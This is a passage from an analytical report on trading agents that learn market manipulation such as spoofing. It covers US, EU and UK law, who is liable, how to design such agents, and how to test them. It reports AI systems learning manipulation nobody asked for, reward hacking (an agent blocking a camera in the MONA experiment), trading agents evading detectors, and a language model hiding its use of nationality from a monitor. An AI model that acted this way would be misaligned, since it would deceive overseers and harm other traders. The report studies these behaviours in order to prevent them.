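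In later prosecutions of precious-metals traders at Deutsche Bank and JPMorgan, former colleagues testified about what the traders had been trying to do. In all of these cases, a person had chosen the strategy rather than a program discovering it, and usually someone else could describe that choice to a jury.

The firm in the example has no such witness. Its design documents describe a reward for profit and a penalty for inventory, and its programmers can truthfully testify that nobody asked for decoys. A prosecutor would have to rely on the trading records, which could look much less suspicious than Coscia's. His small orders filled about 445 times as often as his large ones. In the model, using Amazon's fill probabilities, the agent's large buy order fills 8.6% of the time and its later sell order 9.3%. Even with the corrected timing, the sell order fills only about twice as often as the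 buy order.

This comparison favors the agent, because a single unit counts as a fill in the model, while a real order for 600 shares would rarely trade in full. Still, anyone comparing fill rates to find spoofers like Coscia could miss an agent that has learned to mislead others with orders that have a real chance of being filled.

### US securities law

If the agent trades shares, different laws apply. Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act prohibits a series of transactions that creates apparent active trading or moves the price, if the trader's purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. That describes the large order's effect, but requiring a purpose creates the same difficulty as the futures ban.

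Section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5 prohibit manipulative and deceptive conduct more broadly. The Supreme Court has held that negligence is not enough to violate them, but most federal appeals courts accept some form of recklessness. Courts define recklessness differently, as cases cited in the CFTC's guidance show. In one, a person is reckless if the danger of misleading investors was so obvious that they must have known of it. In another, the court considers the defendant's actual state of mind. The first definition is worse for a firm that never looked at what its agent was doing, because a court can infer knowledge from how obvious the danger was.

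A firm that now builds an agent rewarded only for profit will also find it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen manipulation. Before Byrd's experiment in 2022, a developer could plausibly say that such an agent had no reason to spoof. Since then, researchers have published a demonstration in a simulated market and described market conditions under which an optimal agent manipulates.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) may find it easiest to bring a case under Section 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act, which prohibits practices in the sale of securities that operate as a fraud on the buyer. The Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) that negligence is enough to violate this provision. In the example, the defrauded buyer could be the one who pays the agent's asking price because of demand that has already disappeared. The SEC would still have to persuade a court that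 the sequence operated as a fraud, even though every order in it was real and could have traded.

Showing that an unintended strategy is illegal manipulation would not be easy. According to *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation* (Fox and Glosten, 2018), federal appeals courts were sharply divided over whether trading activity alone can ever be illegal manipulation. In 2001, the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that real trades can be illegal solely because of the trader's purpose. The same year, another appeals court required some sign that the defendant had put inaccurate information into the market. A learned strategy is hard to treat as illegal under the first approach, because no person had a manipulative purpose. The second approach fits better, because a large order that soon disappears arguably gives other traders inaccurate information about demand.

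The rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, come closer to a definition based on conduct. FINRA's Rule 5210 prohibits a frequent pattern with these steps:

1. A party enters several limit orders on one side of the book at different prices.
2. The level of supply and demand then changes.
3. The party enters an order on the other side, and it trades.
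4. The party cancels the first set of orders.

The definition doesn't mention intent, so it could apply to a learned strategy. The agent in the model doesn't quite match it, because it posts a single large order at a single price and withdraws that order before the sale instead of afterwards. An agent that kept several bids in the book while its sell order waited would match exactly. Two agents that profit from the same reaction can therefore receive different treatment because one cancels before it trades and the other cancels afterwards.

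### European and British law

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation by its effects. Under Article 12, a person manipulates the market by placing an order that gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. The article separately covers algorithmic strategies that place, change or cancel orders with such an effect, including orders that make it harder for others to identify genuine ones. The United Kingdom kept the regulation in domestic law after leaving the EU, with the same basic definition.

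The drafters chose to include a mental element for spreading false information, which is manipulation only if the person knew, or ought to have known, that the information was false. They included no such condition in the part of the article about orders. The English Court of Appeal had already reached a similar result under earlier legislation in *Winterflood Securities v. Financial Services Authority* (2010), where it held that the regulator did not have to prove that the defendants had acted for the purpose of misleading the market.

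A European regulator could therefore begin with the firm's order records, which show that the agent owned shares, posted a large bid that changed the balance of the book, removed it, and then sold. The regulation lists orders that change the visible book and are removed before execution as an indicator of manipulation, though not proof on its own. The firm would also gain little from arguing that the imbalance was brief. In *IMC Securities* (2011), a case about a Dutch market maker, the EU's Court of Justice held that an abnormal price doesn't have to last for any minimum time to count as manipulation.

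The firm's best argument would be that the signal wasn't false, because for half a second anyone could have sold to the agent at that price. A market maker that posts a large honest bid and withdraws it after bad news also leaves other traders with an outdated impression. To answer this, the regulator would have to look at the whole sequence, and could ask why an agent with shares to sell repeatedly displayed more demand than it needed.

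If the signal was misleading, the firm can still avoid liability by proving that it had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice, meaning one that a regulator has formally recognised. But a recognised practice is unlikely to cover large bids from a market maker that is trying to sell.

Intent matters much more when the authorities choose a penalty. EU regulators must consider the person's degree of responsibility when setting a fine, so an unnoticed strategy should draw a smaller fine than a deliberate one. The maximum fine for a company must still be at least €15 million or 15% of its annual turnover. The EU's 2014 directive on criminal sanctions requires countries to make manipulation a crime at least when it is serious and intentional. In Britain, the criminal offence of creating a misleading impression also requires the defendant to have intended that impression.

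Coscia's case shows how the systems can overlap. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined him about $900,000 in 2013 for trading on a London futures exchange, two years before his American conviction. His conduct was deliberate and would have been illegal under either test. The firm in the example might receive only the European or British fine.

### Whether only one statute bans spoofing

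García Arenas writes that the American statute for commodities markets is the only existing legislation that explicitly outlaws spoofing. He gives this as a reason for studying quote-based manipulation in general.

The claim is fair for US federal statutes, because the securities laws reach spoofing through broader bans on manipulation and fraud, but it doesn't hold elsewhere. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation itself doesn't use the word "spoofing", but the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2016/522, which is also binding law, gives "layering and spoofing" as the usual name for entering large orders on one side of the book in order to trade on the other, then removing them. China's revised Securities Law, in force since 2020, prohibits placing and withdrawing frequent or large orders without intending to trade.

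The correction matters to a firm because these texts use different tests. The European example resembles the American definition in referring to orders with no intention of execution, but the wider offence it illustrates doesn't require that intention. A compliance team that searches only for laws containing the word "spoofing" would think the rules are mostly about intent.

### An agent that wants its order to fill

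The American definition also has a problem with round-trip manipulation, in which the agent earns more if its misleading order fills. Suppose a human trader designed this strategy and admitted that he posted the large bid to tilt the book, hoped someone would sell to him, and planned to use the tilt to resell quickly. He intended to mislead other traders but did not intend to cancel the bid before execution, so on the ordinary reading of the statute he did not spoof.

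A trader who did not plan to cancel his bid could still have broken Rule 180.1 or the securities laws, which do not require such a plan. The European definition does not distinguish him from a spoofer, because other traders see the same misleading bid. García Arenas takes a similar view, that spoofing is wrong because the order creates misleading information that helps the trader buy or sell.

The difference between a spoofer and a round-trip manipulator can be tiny. For an agent that is long $q$ units, the value of having its large buy order filled instead of left unfilled is

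$$D=\frac{\vartheta}{2}-\alpha(2q+1)-\delta\,(V_q-V_{q+1}),$$

where $\vartheta$ is the quoted spread, $\alpha$ the inventory aversion and $\delta$ the discount factor. $V_q$ is the expected future reward at the next step with inventory $q$, so the last term is what the extra unit costs the agent later. If $D$ is positive, the agent does better when the order fills.

For an agent with two shares, a spread of 1.2 cents, $\alpha=0.0001$ and $\delta=0.95$, the fill earns $0.0060 and adds $0.0005 to the immediate penalty. If the agent estimates the later cost of a third share at $0.0040, $D$ is $0.0017 and the agent is a round-trip manipulator. If it estimates that cost at $0.0070, $D$ is about −$0.0012 and the agent is a spoofer. The classification changes at roughly $0.0058. Under a test that treats the agent's preference as intent, the firm's liability for spoofing could therefore depend on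 a difference of a fraction of a cent in an estimate the agent learned from noisy data.

### Value estimates as evidence of purpose

An investigator can read an algorithm's estimates directly, unlike a human trader's thoughts. Some of these estimates would help a court, but $D$ by itself is weak evidence of purpose. Honest market makers also have orders they would rather not see filled, especially just after bad news, before they have had time to cancel. An agent with a negative $D$ might have posted a sincere order that has since become unattractive.

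Comparing the estimated values of posting a large order and a small one would be more revealing. In García Arenas's model, any difference comes from the order's effect on the book. In a real market, a large order can also earn more simply because more of it can trade, so an investigator would have to run experiments to separate the two effects.

A Q-learning agent stores an estimate of each order's value, but the agent of Cheridito and Weiss estimates only the value of states, so an investigator would have to estimate a particular order's value by running the policy many times in a simulator. The firm's experts would dispute the simulator's accuracy.

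An agent's estimate is also not legally the same as a person's intent. The Commodity Exchange Act prohibits conduct by a "person", and it attributes the acts of employees and other people to the company they work for. A trading program is not a person, even though computer scientists call it an agent. Its estimates can show what the strategy was good for, but a prosecutor would still need to connect that to the intent of someone at the firm.

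The estimates may therefore be more useful as evidence of what the firm knew. Suppose an engineer compares the values of large and small orders, sees that most of the profit comes from other traders' reactions, and emails the result to the head of trading. If the firm keeps the agent running, a prosecutor can point to someone who understood the strategy and chose to continue it. This gives firms an incentive not to run the comparison, unless the law also penalises them for failing to check.

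### Do intent tests fail for learned strategies?

Several legal scholars think learning agents expose a basic weakness in manipulation law. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021), in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, focus on the "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining why a complex model acts as it does. They worry that market-abuse rules assume a human whose intentions a court can establish.

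The argument is strong for the first weeks of the example. The developer intended to make a profit, which is legal. The agent learned to spoof on its own, and its policy may be too complicated for anyone to interpret. Other traders lose as much as they would to a deliberate spoofer, but a court that requires proof of a plan to cancel orders will not find it. Byrd notes that it seems impossible for a human trader to spoof inadvertently, so lawmakers had little reason to consider unintentional spoofing.

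The argument that the firm did not intend to cancel its bids becomes weaker once somebody there notices the pattern. Suppose that in the third month the exchange asks the firm about its cancelled bids, and the head of trading looks at a chart of the sequence and leaves the agent running. From then on the firm is using a strategy that it understands. A court could reasonably treat a decision to keep sending orders that the firm expects to cancel as intent to cancel them, though the defence would argue that knowing about a side effect is different from wanting it. The quality of the warning would also matter, because an alert that shows the large bid, the cancellation and the sale together is much harder to ignore than one about a high cancellation rate.

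Even before the alert, a firm could meet the recklessness standard under Rule 180.1 or Rule 10b-5 if it let an agent choose its own order sizes, rewarded it only for profit and never examined its trading. A firm that ran sensible tests but missed the strategy probably wouldn't. That seems fair, but it leaves traders to bear their losses from an undetected strategy.

A firm can also be liable for failing to supervise, even if nobody was reckless. CFTC Regulation 166.3 requires registered firms to supervise their business diligently, and the CFTC treats a breach as a separate violation that doesn't require proof of spoofing. When JPMorgan paid $920 million in 2020 to settle spoofing charges, the CFTC also found that its brokerage unit had failed to act on warnings, including internal surveillance alerts and questions from an exchange. In December 2024, CFTC staff reminded registered firms that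 existing obligations apply when they use artificial intelligence, but did not create a separate standard for learned strategies.

Regulation 166.3 covers only firms and people registered with the CFTC, and a firm that trades futures solely with its own money may not have to register. Exchange rules partly fill this gap. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's Rule 575, for example, bans messages sent with reckless disregard for their effect on orderly trading, and it applies to anyone who trades there.

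European law drops intent from the definition of manipulation altogether. This deals with the scholars' main objection, but regulators still have to find the manipulation and decide who is responsible. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU MAR Enforcement Regime* questions whether European enforcement is a credible deterrent, because manipulation is harder to detect when markets are spread across many countries, and responsibility is harder to assign when trading systems are self-learning. Other traders bear the losses if firms don't pay for the harm their agents cause.

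A low chance of detection is a serious problem under any definition of manipulation. If regulators catch one manipulative strategy in 50, the fine has to be 50 times the profit to wipe out the average gain. A fine also won't affect what the agent learns unless the developer includes it in the reward. Liability can therefore deter manipulation only by influencing the people who design the agent and decide whether to keep using it.

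An effect-based rule can also discourage honest market making. The Futures Industry Association's point about practices that look alike applies here, because honest market makers also post large orders and cancel most of them. If they fear that a regulator will later call an honest bid misleading, they may quote smaller amounts, and everyone else will find it harder to trade. Under European law, avoiding this depends largely on how regulators and courts judge what is misleading. American futures law avoids it by requiring intent, but this leaves some harmful strategies unpunished.

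### Developers, firms and supervisors

The table compares who could be liable if nobody had known about the strategy.

| | US futures | US securities | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Little risk, because helping someone spoof requires knowledge of the scheme | Little risk of fraud liability without recklessness, but possible exposure for negligence | Possible liability for people who took part in the decision to trade |
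| Trading firm | Not spoofing, but possible liability for recklessness or poor supervision | Possible liability for recklessness, negligence or weak controls | Liable if the orders were likely to mislead, and for weak controls |
| Supervising individual | Liable for a firm's violation if they controlled it and did not act in good faith | Liable for poor supervision, usually only if a person under them broke the law | In the UK, senior managers can be liable if they did not take reasonable steps |

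A developer who knows nothing about the manipulation is in the strongest legal position. Coscia's programmer testified for the prosecution and did not face charges. Prosecutors did charge Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had built a custom trading tool for Navinder Sarao, a British trader who pleaded guilty to spoofing. At the trial in 2019, the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree whether he had helped Sarao to spoof, and the government dropped the case. Someone who had written only a general learning algorithm would be even harder to convict than Thakkar, who had written a specific feature that his client used to spoof.

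Developers inside brokerage firms have more direct obligations. García Arenas mentions that FINRA requires people who develop trading algorithms to register as securities traders, which brings them under its own and the SEC's trading rules. An outside software supplier has no such status, although the buyer might sue it for breach of contract if the agent's trading leads to a fine.

The trading firm is the easiest party for regulators to target because it sends the orders, keeps the profit and controls the agent. The SEC's case against Knight Capital shows that regulators can punish a firm when its algorithm does something nobody wanted. In 2012 a software error made Knight send millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, and it lost more than $460 million. The SEC fined it $12 million for inadequate controls on its access to the market, without having to prove that Knight meant to disrupt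 trading. European rules on algorithmic trading similarly require firms to test their systems and have controls that stop them being used for market abuse.

An individual supervisor's liability depends more on the wording of the rules. Under the Securities Exchange Act, the SEC can penalise someone for failing to supervise "another person" who commits a violation. If the agent found the strategy by itself and no employee broke the law, the supervisor can argue that there was no such person. British law leaves less room for that defence. If a firm breaks the rules in an area that a senior manager is responsible for, the FCA can act against the manager if it shows that they didn't take the steps a reasonable person in their position would have taken to prevent it.

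A manager who approved the agent would want records showing what the firm tested, what it found and who could switch the agent off. The same records would help a regulator if they showed that someone had seen the large orders working as decoys and approved the agent anyway.

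## Building an agent that does not gain from misleading quotes

A firm has less to explain to a regulator if its agent earns nothing extra by misleading other traders. The designer can influence this through the orders the agent may send, how far ahead it looks, how heavily its reward penalises inventory, any penalty for suspicious trading, and the market it trains in. Each choice also restricts an honest market maker, and each leaves some forms of manipulation that another may have to prevent.

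### Limits on what the agent can post

*The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a proposal for supervising AI in finance, notes that a profit-maximising trader in a simulated market could discover spoofing if it can place and cancel limit orders. A market maker needs to do both, so its designer can only limit how it does them.

The most direct limit is on order size. Suppose other traders have $V^b$ units at the best bid and $V^a$ at the best ask. If the agent adds a bid for $x$ units, the volume imbalance rises by

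$$\frac{2xV^a}{(V^b+V^a)(V^b+V^a+x)}.$$

The table applies this formula to the average queues that García Arenas reports for Nasdaq.

| Stock | Shares at best bid / ask | Bid that makes the book buy-heavy | Rise in imbalance from a 200-share bid | Cap at 10% of the bid queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 2,120 / 2,078 | 2,036 | 0.05 | 212 |
| Amazon | 533 / 571 | 609 | 0.16 | 53 |
| Tesla | 194 / 198 | 202 | 0.34 | 19 |
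| Microsoft | 114 / 119 | 124 | 0.47 | 11 |

A fixed cap of 200 shares would be strict in Cisco and useless in Microsoft, whereas a cap of 10% of other traders' volume limits the rise in imbalance to about 0.05 in all four stocks. In Amazon, the agent would then gain little from skewing the order book. A capped bid would raise a sell order's chance of a fill within half a second from 5.7% to about 5.9%, assuming that fill probabilities rise evenly between the middle of the neutral range and the middle of the buy-heavy range.

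The cap reduces the depth a market maker can offer. One that used to bid for 500 Amazon shares could now bid for only 53. The cap also shrinks when other traders withdraw, so the agent would offer the least depth when traders most need its quotes.

An agent could get around a cap on single orders by splitting a large order into smaller ones, and several agents at the same firm could together unbalance the order book. The cap therefore has to apply to the firm's combined visible orders in the stock, including those behind the best price. It also needs to account for both the size of the orders and their distance from the best price, which *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) uses to describe new orders when predicting price movements on cryptocurrency exchanges.

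Cheridito and Weiss limit their agent to $M$ lots in total, which prevents splitting, but they don't relate $M$ to the size of the book. In their example, $M$ is 5 and other traders have one lot at the best bid. The agent could place all its lots there and hold five of the six lots at that price.

A minimum resting time makes a misleading order riskier because the trader can't cancel it quickly. In a buy-heavy Amazon book, a new bid at the best price has a 4.8% chance of filling within half a second and a 42% chance within five seconds. That risk deters a spoofer, but not a round-trip manipulator, who wants the order to fill. In García Arenas's model, every order rests for a full step. With five-second steps in Amazon, an agent that started with no inventory still produced about 25 manipulative sequences in 50 steps, compared with 27 with half-second steps. The model probably understates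 the deterrent, because it lets only one unit of a large order fill.

A resting time would cost honest market makers money whenever news arrives, because they could not withdraw an outdated bid for several seconds. They would quote wider spreads to cover the losses.

A limit on one-sided quoting works better if it depends on inventory. A rule that always required equal bids and asks would stop an agent with too many shares from offering more and bidding less. The designer could require that the agent's bid be no larger than its ask while it is long, and the reverse while it is short. This blocks the large buy order in García Arenas's definition of manipulation but leaves the agent free to reduce its position. The rule should also count only asks near the best price, because otherwise the agent could satisfy it with an ask too far away to trade.

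At zero inventory this rule has no direction to restrict, so only the size cap applies. Neither limit stops manipulation through trades. Tsaknaki and colleagues prove that, when price impact is non-linear, trade-based manipulation can have a positive expected profit even for a trader with only two trading speeds.

### How far ahead the agent looks

An agent that values only the current step gains nothing from a tilt that pays off in the next one. In García Arenas's model, such an agent is indifferent between large and small orders, so it might still post large ones by chance. A very small penalty on order size would make it prefer small ones.

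The discount factor may not have to be zero. By this report's own calculation, using the earlier Amazon figures with corrected timing and no inventory penalty, a large buy order in a neutral book beats a small one only if the discount factor is above about 0.35. But designers normally choose values such as 0.95 or 0.999, so even lowering it to 0.35 would be a drastic change.

The drawback is that a short-sighted agent can take on too much inventory. If an agent trading Amazon stock already holds four shares and has an inventory aversion of $0.0001, buying a fifth earns half the spread, $0.006, and adds $0.0009 to the inventory penalty for this step. A short-sighted agent would buy the share because it counts only this step's penalty. However, a sell order in a neutral book takes about 18 steps to fill on average, so the extra penalty totals about $0.016, which is more than the trade earns.

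Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep useful foresight while removing the rest. Their training method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, rewards each action with

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A,$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent maximises this sum one step at a time. It can still learn plans that the overseer expects to work, but it gets no credit for later gains that the overseer did not foresee.

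One MONA experiment uses a simple grid in which an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the round when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can eventually push both in. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera, while the agent trained with MONA pushed in one box as intended.

For a market maker, the approval could be a formula for the future cost of inventory. With a discount factor of 0.95 and Amazon's neutral fill probability, a share stays in inventory for the equivalent of about ten undiscounted steps. The designer could therefore replace the $0.0001 penalty with a one-time charge of about $0.001 times the square of inventory. The agent would then bid only while

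$$0.006 > 0.001\,(2q+1),$$

so it would stop buying once it held three shares. The formula gives no extra credit for a buy-heavy book.

A market maker might lose less from this than other agents would. In García Arenas's model, small orders don't affect the next state of the order book, so an honest agent needs foresight only to manage inventory. In a real market, it also needs to know what its place in the queue is worth and how prices tend to move after a fill. The designer would have to supply estimates of both.

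Farquhar and colleagues did not test MONA on a trading agent. They advise against using it for today's systems because it may reduce performance, and they recommend better monitoring first. Their advice concerns AI systems in general, and a market maker whose profitable strategies may be illegal has more reason to accept lower performance.

The method fails if the approval depends on what the agent's actions led to. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the results of running a fixed copy of another agent from that point onwards, the unwanted strategy returned. A trading firm would make the same mistake if it estimated the value of a position by running last month's agent in a simulator whose traders react to displayed orders. The approval would then include the profit from tilting the book.

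MONA also does not prevent exploits that pay off within a single step. Cheridito and Weiss's agent acts in 30-second steps, so it could post a large bid and a genuine ask together and collect all the profit within one step, and even half a second is a long time for a fast trading program.

Valuing inventory at the current mid-price in the reward creates another single-step incentive, because it rewards the agent immediately for a price rise the agent helped cause. Over a whole episode, these paper gains and losses cancel out, so Cheridito and Weiss can include them to speed up learning without changing the best policy. They don't cancel out for an agent that looks only one step ahead, so such an agent should earn reward only from its fills, measured against a mid-price from before its order appeared.

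A designer who wants to keep a long horizon could instead stop crediting the agent for influencing other traders. In García Arenas's model, this means calculating the value of a large order as if the order did not affect how the book moves between regimes. Large and small orders are then worth the same at any discount factor. The drawback is that an honest agent also needs to account for some of its influence. A large sell order can make the book sell-heavy and drive buyers away, and an agent trained without that effect would offer too much at once.

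### Why more inventory aversion is not enough

García Arenas proves that an agent with enough inventory aversion will not manipulate in any state where it has a position. For a long agent, manipulation is impossible if $\alpha$ is above

$$\bar\alpha(\omega,q)=\vartheta\;\frac{\tfrac12\,(p^b_\omega-p^a_\omega)+\tfrac1m}{p^a_\omega(2q-1)+p^b_\omega(2q+1)},$$

where $\vartheta$ is the quoted spread, $p^b_\omega$ and $p^a_\omega$ are the fill probabilities of buy and sell limit orders, and $m$ is the smallest probability with which an untouched book moves from one regime to another or stays where it is. For a short agent, the two fill probabilities swap places and $q$ is the size of the short position. To rule out manipulation everywhere, $\alpha$ has to exceed the largest of these values, which occurs with one unit of inventory.

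The term $1/m$ comes from a deliberately cautious argument. García Arenas compares the best strategy with one that starts in a worse book and copies the best strategy's every inventory change with market orders. Copying costs at most one spread per step, and the two books reach the same regime within $1/m$ steps on average. A better book is therefore worth at most $\vartheta/m$.

The following lower limit on the bound is this report's own derivation. A book has three possible regimes at the next step, and their probabilities add up to one. The smallest is at most 1/3, so $1/m$ is at least 3. Fill probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the numerator is more than $3-0.5=2.5$. With an inventory of one, the denominator is $p^a_\omega+3p^b_\omega$, which is less than 4. Hence

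$$\bar\alpha > \frac{2.5}{4}\,\vartheta = 0.625\,\vartheta.$$

The numerator and denominator cannot reach these extremes together. The fraction falls as either fill probability rises, so its lower limit is $3/4$, when both probabilities are 1. The guarantee therefore always requires an aversion of more than 0.75 of the spread. For Amazon at half-second steps, $m$ is 0.13 and the bound is about 35 spreads, or $0.42. At that level, the penalty for holding a single share for half a second would be about 70 times what the agent earns from a fill.

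García Arenas advises keeping $\alpha$ several orders of magnitude below the spread, because otherwise the agent will not make a market. In his model, an agent with no inventory earns half a spread when its order fills and immediately incurs a penalty of $\alpha$, and having a position can only reduce its later rewards. If $\alpha$ is more than half the spread, the agent never quotes. The guarantee therefore holds only at values of $\alpha$ where the agent has already stopped making a market.

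The true threshold is lower than the bound, since an agent that starts with no inventory and never trades cannot manipulate. But even below the bound, raising aversion may make honest quoting with small orders unprofitable before it does the same to manipulation with large ones. For Amazon with a discount factor of 0.95, small orders from zero inventory stop being worthwhile at an aversion of about 0.087 spreads, and large ones at about 0.09. The large order stays worthwhile at a slightly higher aversion because, if it fills, the agent has a share to sell and a buy-heavy book in which to sell it. These figures are also this report's own, and they rely on the model's assumption that a large order always tilts the next book.

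Moderate increases in aversion still reduce manipulation a little. In García Arenas's simulations of Amazon, an agent with an aversion of 0.00001 produced about 32 manipulative sequences in 50 steps, and one with ten times that aversion produced about 27. These figures assume that some columns in his table are in the wrong order, as its repeated values suggest. A designer has stronger reasons than preventing manipulation to include an inventory penalty, such as steadier profits.

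### Penalties and filters that use a detector

In the model of Cartea and colleagues, an investor spoofs less as the expected fine rises, and a designer can subtract a similar fine from the agent's reward. The simplest version charges the agent for every large order, so it needs no detector. In the long-run Amazon calculation with corrected timing, a charge of about 0.022 half-spreads per large order removes the gain from manipulation, while the model's original timing requires about 0.03. Real charges would need to be higher if tilting the book also moved the price, and they would discourage honest traders from posting large orders.

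A detector could reserve the penalty for orders that look manipulative. The trouble is that the agent then learns to maximise profit minus the penalty, and a manipulative strategy that the detector misses is one of the best ways to do that. Suppose an agent has three strategies available and pays a penalty of $\lambda$ times the detector's reading:

| Strategy | Profit | Detector reading | Reward with λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
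|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Crude manipulation | 1.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −2.70 | −6.70 |
| Subtle manipulation | 1.20 | 0.05 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Without a penalty, the agent learns the crude strategy. With $\lambda=1$ or $\lambda=5$, it learns the subtle one, and the detector's average reading falls from 0.80 to 0.05 even though the agent still manipulates. With $\lambda=10$, it learns the honest strategy. But if the detector rated the subtle strategy no higher than the honest one, no penalty would make the agent honest. Byrd's guided agents, which had low readings and high profits, may be an example of this problem.

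According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), Wang and Wellman found that spoofing could adapt to evade a series of improved detectors but became less effective in the process. Even an imperfect detector can therefore reduce the harm, although its readings will exaggerate the reduction.

Farquhar and colleagues saw something similar in a language model that reviewed invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text. Nationality was the best predictor of the correct decision, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model almost never triggered the monitor, but nationality still affected its decisions. In one case, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

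The experiment shows that the behaviour a monitor is supposed to prevent can occur even when the monitor detects no problem. It does not show that the monitor caused the evasion. Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid them. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before training.

It is safer to keep a detector out of training and use it to block orders in the live market. The agent then can't learn the detector's weaknesses, unless the firm retrains it on data from when the detector was blocking orders. Blocking may leave the agent with only one of a planned pair of quotes, so the designer needs a fallback, such as cancelling all orders and reducing the position with small ones. If a firm does train against a detector, it should judge the result with a different one.

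### The market in which the agent trains

Replay is a useful safeguard because the traders in it never respond to the agent, so the agent can't learn to profit from their reactions. It also can't learn that its large sell orders scare buyers away.

An agent trained on replay data could also carry out a manipulative sequence without having learned to profit from one. It learns from the data that sell orders fill faster in a buy-heavy book. If it then posts a large bid in the live market for a legitimate reason, and the bid makes the book buy-heavy, it will tend to sell. Other traders see a large bid followed by a sale, just as they would from a manipulator. The remedy is to subtract the agent's own orders from the volumes it observes, so that it does not treat its own bid as a sign of demand.

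When a simulator's traders respond to displayed orders, an agent can learn to be cautious about the size of its own quotes, but it can also learn to attract buyers with misleading bids. In Yang and Xu's simulator, every fill moves the price against the agent. As a compromise, a designer could make quotes work only against the agent too, so that a large ask would reduce its chance of selling but a large bid would not increase it. The agent would still learn caution about its own size, but not that it can attract buyers.

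Errors in a simulator can also create strategies that would not exist in a real market. Tsaknaki and colleagues warn that a trading agent may learn to exploit the simulator's price-impact rule even when the resulting behaviour is unrealistic. If an agent earns an unexpectedly high profit, the designer needs to find out which rule produced it.

Live learning gives the firm the least control over what the agent discovers. García Arenas simulated it with two market makers that first trained separately and then kept learning while they traded against each other. In Amazon at half-second steps, starting from zero inventory, they produced about 31 and 33 manipulative sequences in 50 steps before the continued learning, and 21 and 32 after it. Continued learning did not remove the manipulation, but both agents had already learned it from a model in which large orders tilt the order book, so the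 simulation doesn't show that they would have discovered it live.

The agents also experimented far more than a real firm could afford. After 100,000 half-second steps, or a little over two trading days, each agent still chose a random action 37% of the time. For this reason, García Arenas expects firms to do most of their training offline.

The firm can stop live learning by freezing the policy before release. But if it later retrains the agent on its own trading records, the agent can learn from how other traders reacted to its quotes. Such retraining is a slower form of live learning and needs the same precautions.

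### A specification for one agent

The design below combines these choices for a stock like Amazon, with half-second steps and lots of 50 shares. Half the spread is worth about $0.30 per lot. The design is this report's own illustration and is untested.

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Order size | One lot on each side at the best price; all the firm's visible bids together, and all its asks together, stay within 10% of other traders' volume |
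| Direction | No bid larger than the ask while long; no ask larger than the bid while short |
| Cancellation | Allowed at any time, so that the agent can react to news |
| Inputs | Volumes with the firm's own orders removed |
| Horizon | One step |
| Reward for a fill | $0.30 a lot, less $0.04 for the average adverse price move, estimated from records that predate the agent |
| Inventory charge | $0.05 times the square of the number of lots held, with a limit of five lots |
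| Training market | Other traders respond to the agent's quotes only in ways that hurt it |
| After release | Frozen policy, with a detector that the training never used |

A fill is worth $0.26 after the deduction, and buying one more lot when the agent holds $q$ adds $0.05(2q+1)$ to the charge. The agent therefore quotes on both sides while it holds up to two lots. With three, the extra charge would be $0.35, so it only offers to sell. With four, it pays the spread to sell a lot immediately, unless the book is buy-heavy and a limit order is likely enough to fill. With five, it always sells immediately. When it is short, it does the same with buying and selling reversed.

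Suppose the agent holds two lots and the rest of the market shows 533 shares at the best bid and 571 at the best ask. In García Arenas's model, it might post a bid for several hundred shares to attract buyers. Here it can bid for one lot and must offer at least that much for sale. Its two quotes change the imbalance from −0.034 to −0.032, which should have almost no effect on other traders.

This design has substantial drawbacks for the firm. The agent can't offer more size when spreads are attractive, and it doesn't learn from its own live results. It also doesn't learn the value of waiting in a queue, so the designer would need a separate rule to stop it from giving up good queue positions. The inventory charge also needs regular updates. If the spread doubled and nobody updated the charge, the agent would keep bidding until it reached its five-lot limit.

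## Testing an agent before release and monitoring it in use

The agent specified above should gain almost nothing from misleading quotes, but its designer may have misjudged how other traders react, and the firm will probably retrain it as the market changes. So someone who did not build the agent should test it before release and keep monitoring it afterwards.

### Whether manipulation would pay on the exchange

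Testing can begin before the agent exists, because the incentive to manipulate depends on the market. The tester chooses a step length and classifies the order book at each step as buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy. From the exchange's records, the tester then estimates the average quoted spread, how often the book moves between these three regimes, and the fill probabilities in each. García Arenas's method, which places imaginary orders at the back of the queue, can be used to estimate the fill probabilities. Each exchange needs its own estimates because queues and spreads differ between exchanges.

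Whether Amazon meets García Arenas's conditions depends partly on a gap of only 0.007 between two fill probabilities. Measuring that gap to within 0.002 takes about 160,000 half-second steps, or 23 hours of trading, in each regime. A day of data is therefore far too little, but a month is probably enough.

Measuring how often a large order tilts the next book is harder. The firm may have records of large bids that it withdrew within a step. With 1,000 of them, the tester can estimate to within about three percentage points how often a buy-heavy book followed. But if the firm tends to post large bids when prices are about to rise, the book might have become buy-heavy anyway, so the tester also needs records of similar moments when the firm posted no large orders. The firm should not post large orders just to see what happens, because they could mislead real traders.

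The tester can now solve García Arenas's small decision model twice, once with large orders among the possible actions and once without. The difference in income is the amount manipulation would earn. This comparison works even where his theorem does not apply.

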